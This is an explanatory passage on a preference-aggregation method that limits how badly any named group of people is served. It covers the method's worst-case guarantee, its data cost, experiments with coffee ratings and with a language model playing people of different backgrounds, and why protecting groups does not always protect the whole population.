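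The limit gets worse as choices become more reliable because reliable choices contain less information about how strongly people feel. Someone who always picks the better answer does so whether it is slightly or much better. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this limit in the worst case if each person makes only one comparison. The limit is much closer to 1 for a group whose members share a favourite answer, so how a developer draws the groups still affects how well the method protects them.

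The cost is mainly data. With T comparisons in total, the method ensures that no fixed mix of answers beats what a group receives by an average margin of more than

8√(RH/(Tp)) + 8RH/(Tp),

where p is the group's share of the population and H grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. If the method chooses which pairs to show, R is one less than the number of possible answers. Take six answers, six groups, 95 percent confidence and the same limit on how far the mixes may move from a uniform one as in the experiments. After a million comparisons, the margin for a group with 10 percent of the population could still be as high as 18 percentage points, and for a group with 1 percent it could be 60.

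Going from six groups to 6,000 would require only about two and a half times as many comparisons, provided the smallest group stayed the same size. If groups can overlap, a developer can add one that critics ask for without breaking up any of the others, whereas adding one to a partition means taking people out of existing groups. The main remaining way to manipulate overlapping groups is to leave some out.

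The method did better in experiments than expected from the formula. In the coffee study, 3,369 respondents each rated four coffees. There were six groups, including one of all respondents, one of women and one of people aged 45 or over. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.25 when the same method treated everyone as one group and 1.12 when each coffee was equally likely to be selected. These tests assumed that people always choose the coffee they rate higher, in which case the formula gives no finite limit. In a second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?". The corresponding figures were 1.07, 1.35 and 1.74.

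Protecting every named group does not always protect the population as a whole. Suppose three equally common types of people all want answer A. One group contains types 1 and 2, and the other contains types 2 and 3. If only type 2 gets A, half of each group is satisfied, so both groups have a distortion of 2. But only a third of the population is satisfied, so its distortion is 3. A developer can avoid this by adding the whole population as another group.

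The guarantee also applies to only one prompt at a time, with a fixed list of possible answers, so a million comparisons would cover a single question. The guarantee depends on giving different people different answers, which a constitution for one shared model cannot do. If two equally large groups each value their own principle at 1 and the other group's at 0, any single mix of the two principles gives at least one group no more than half the value it could have had.
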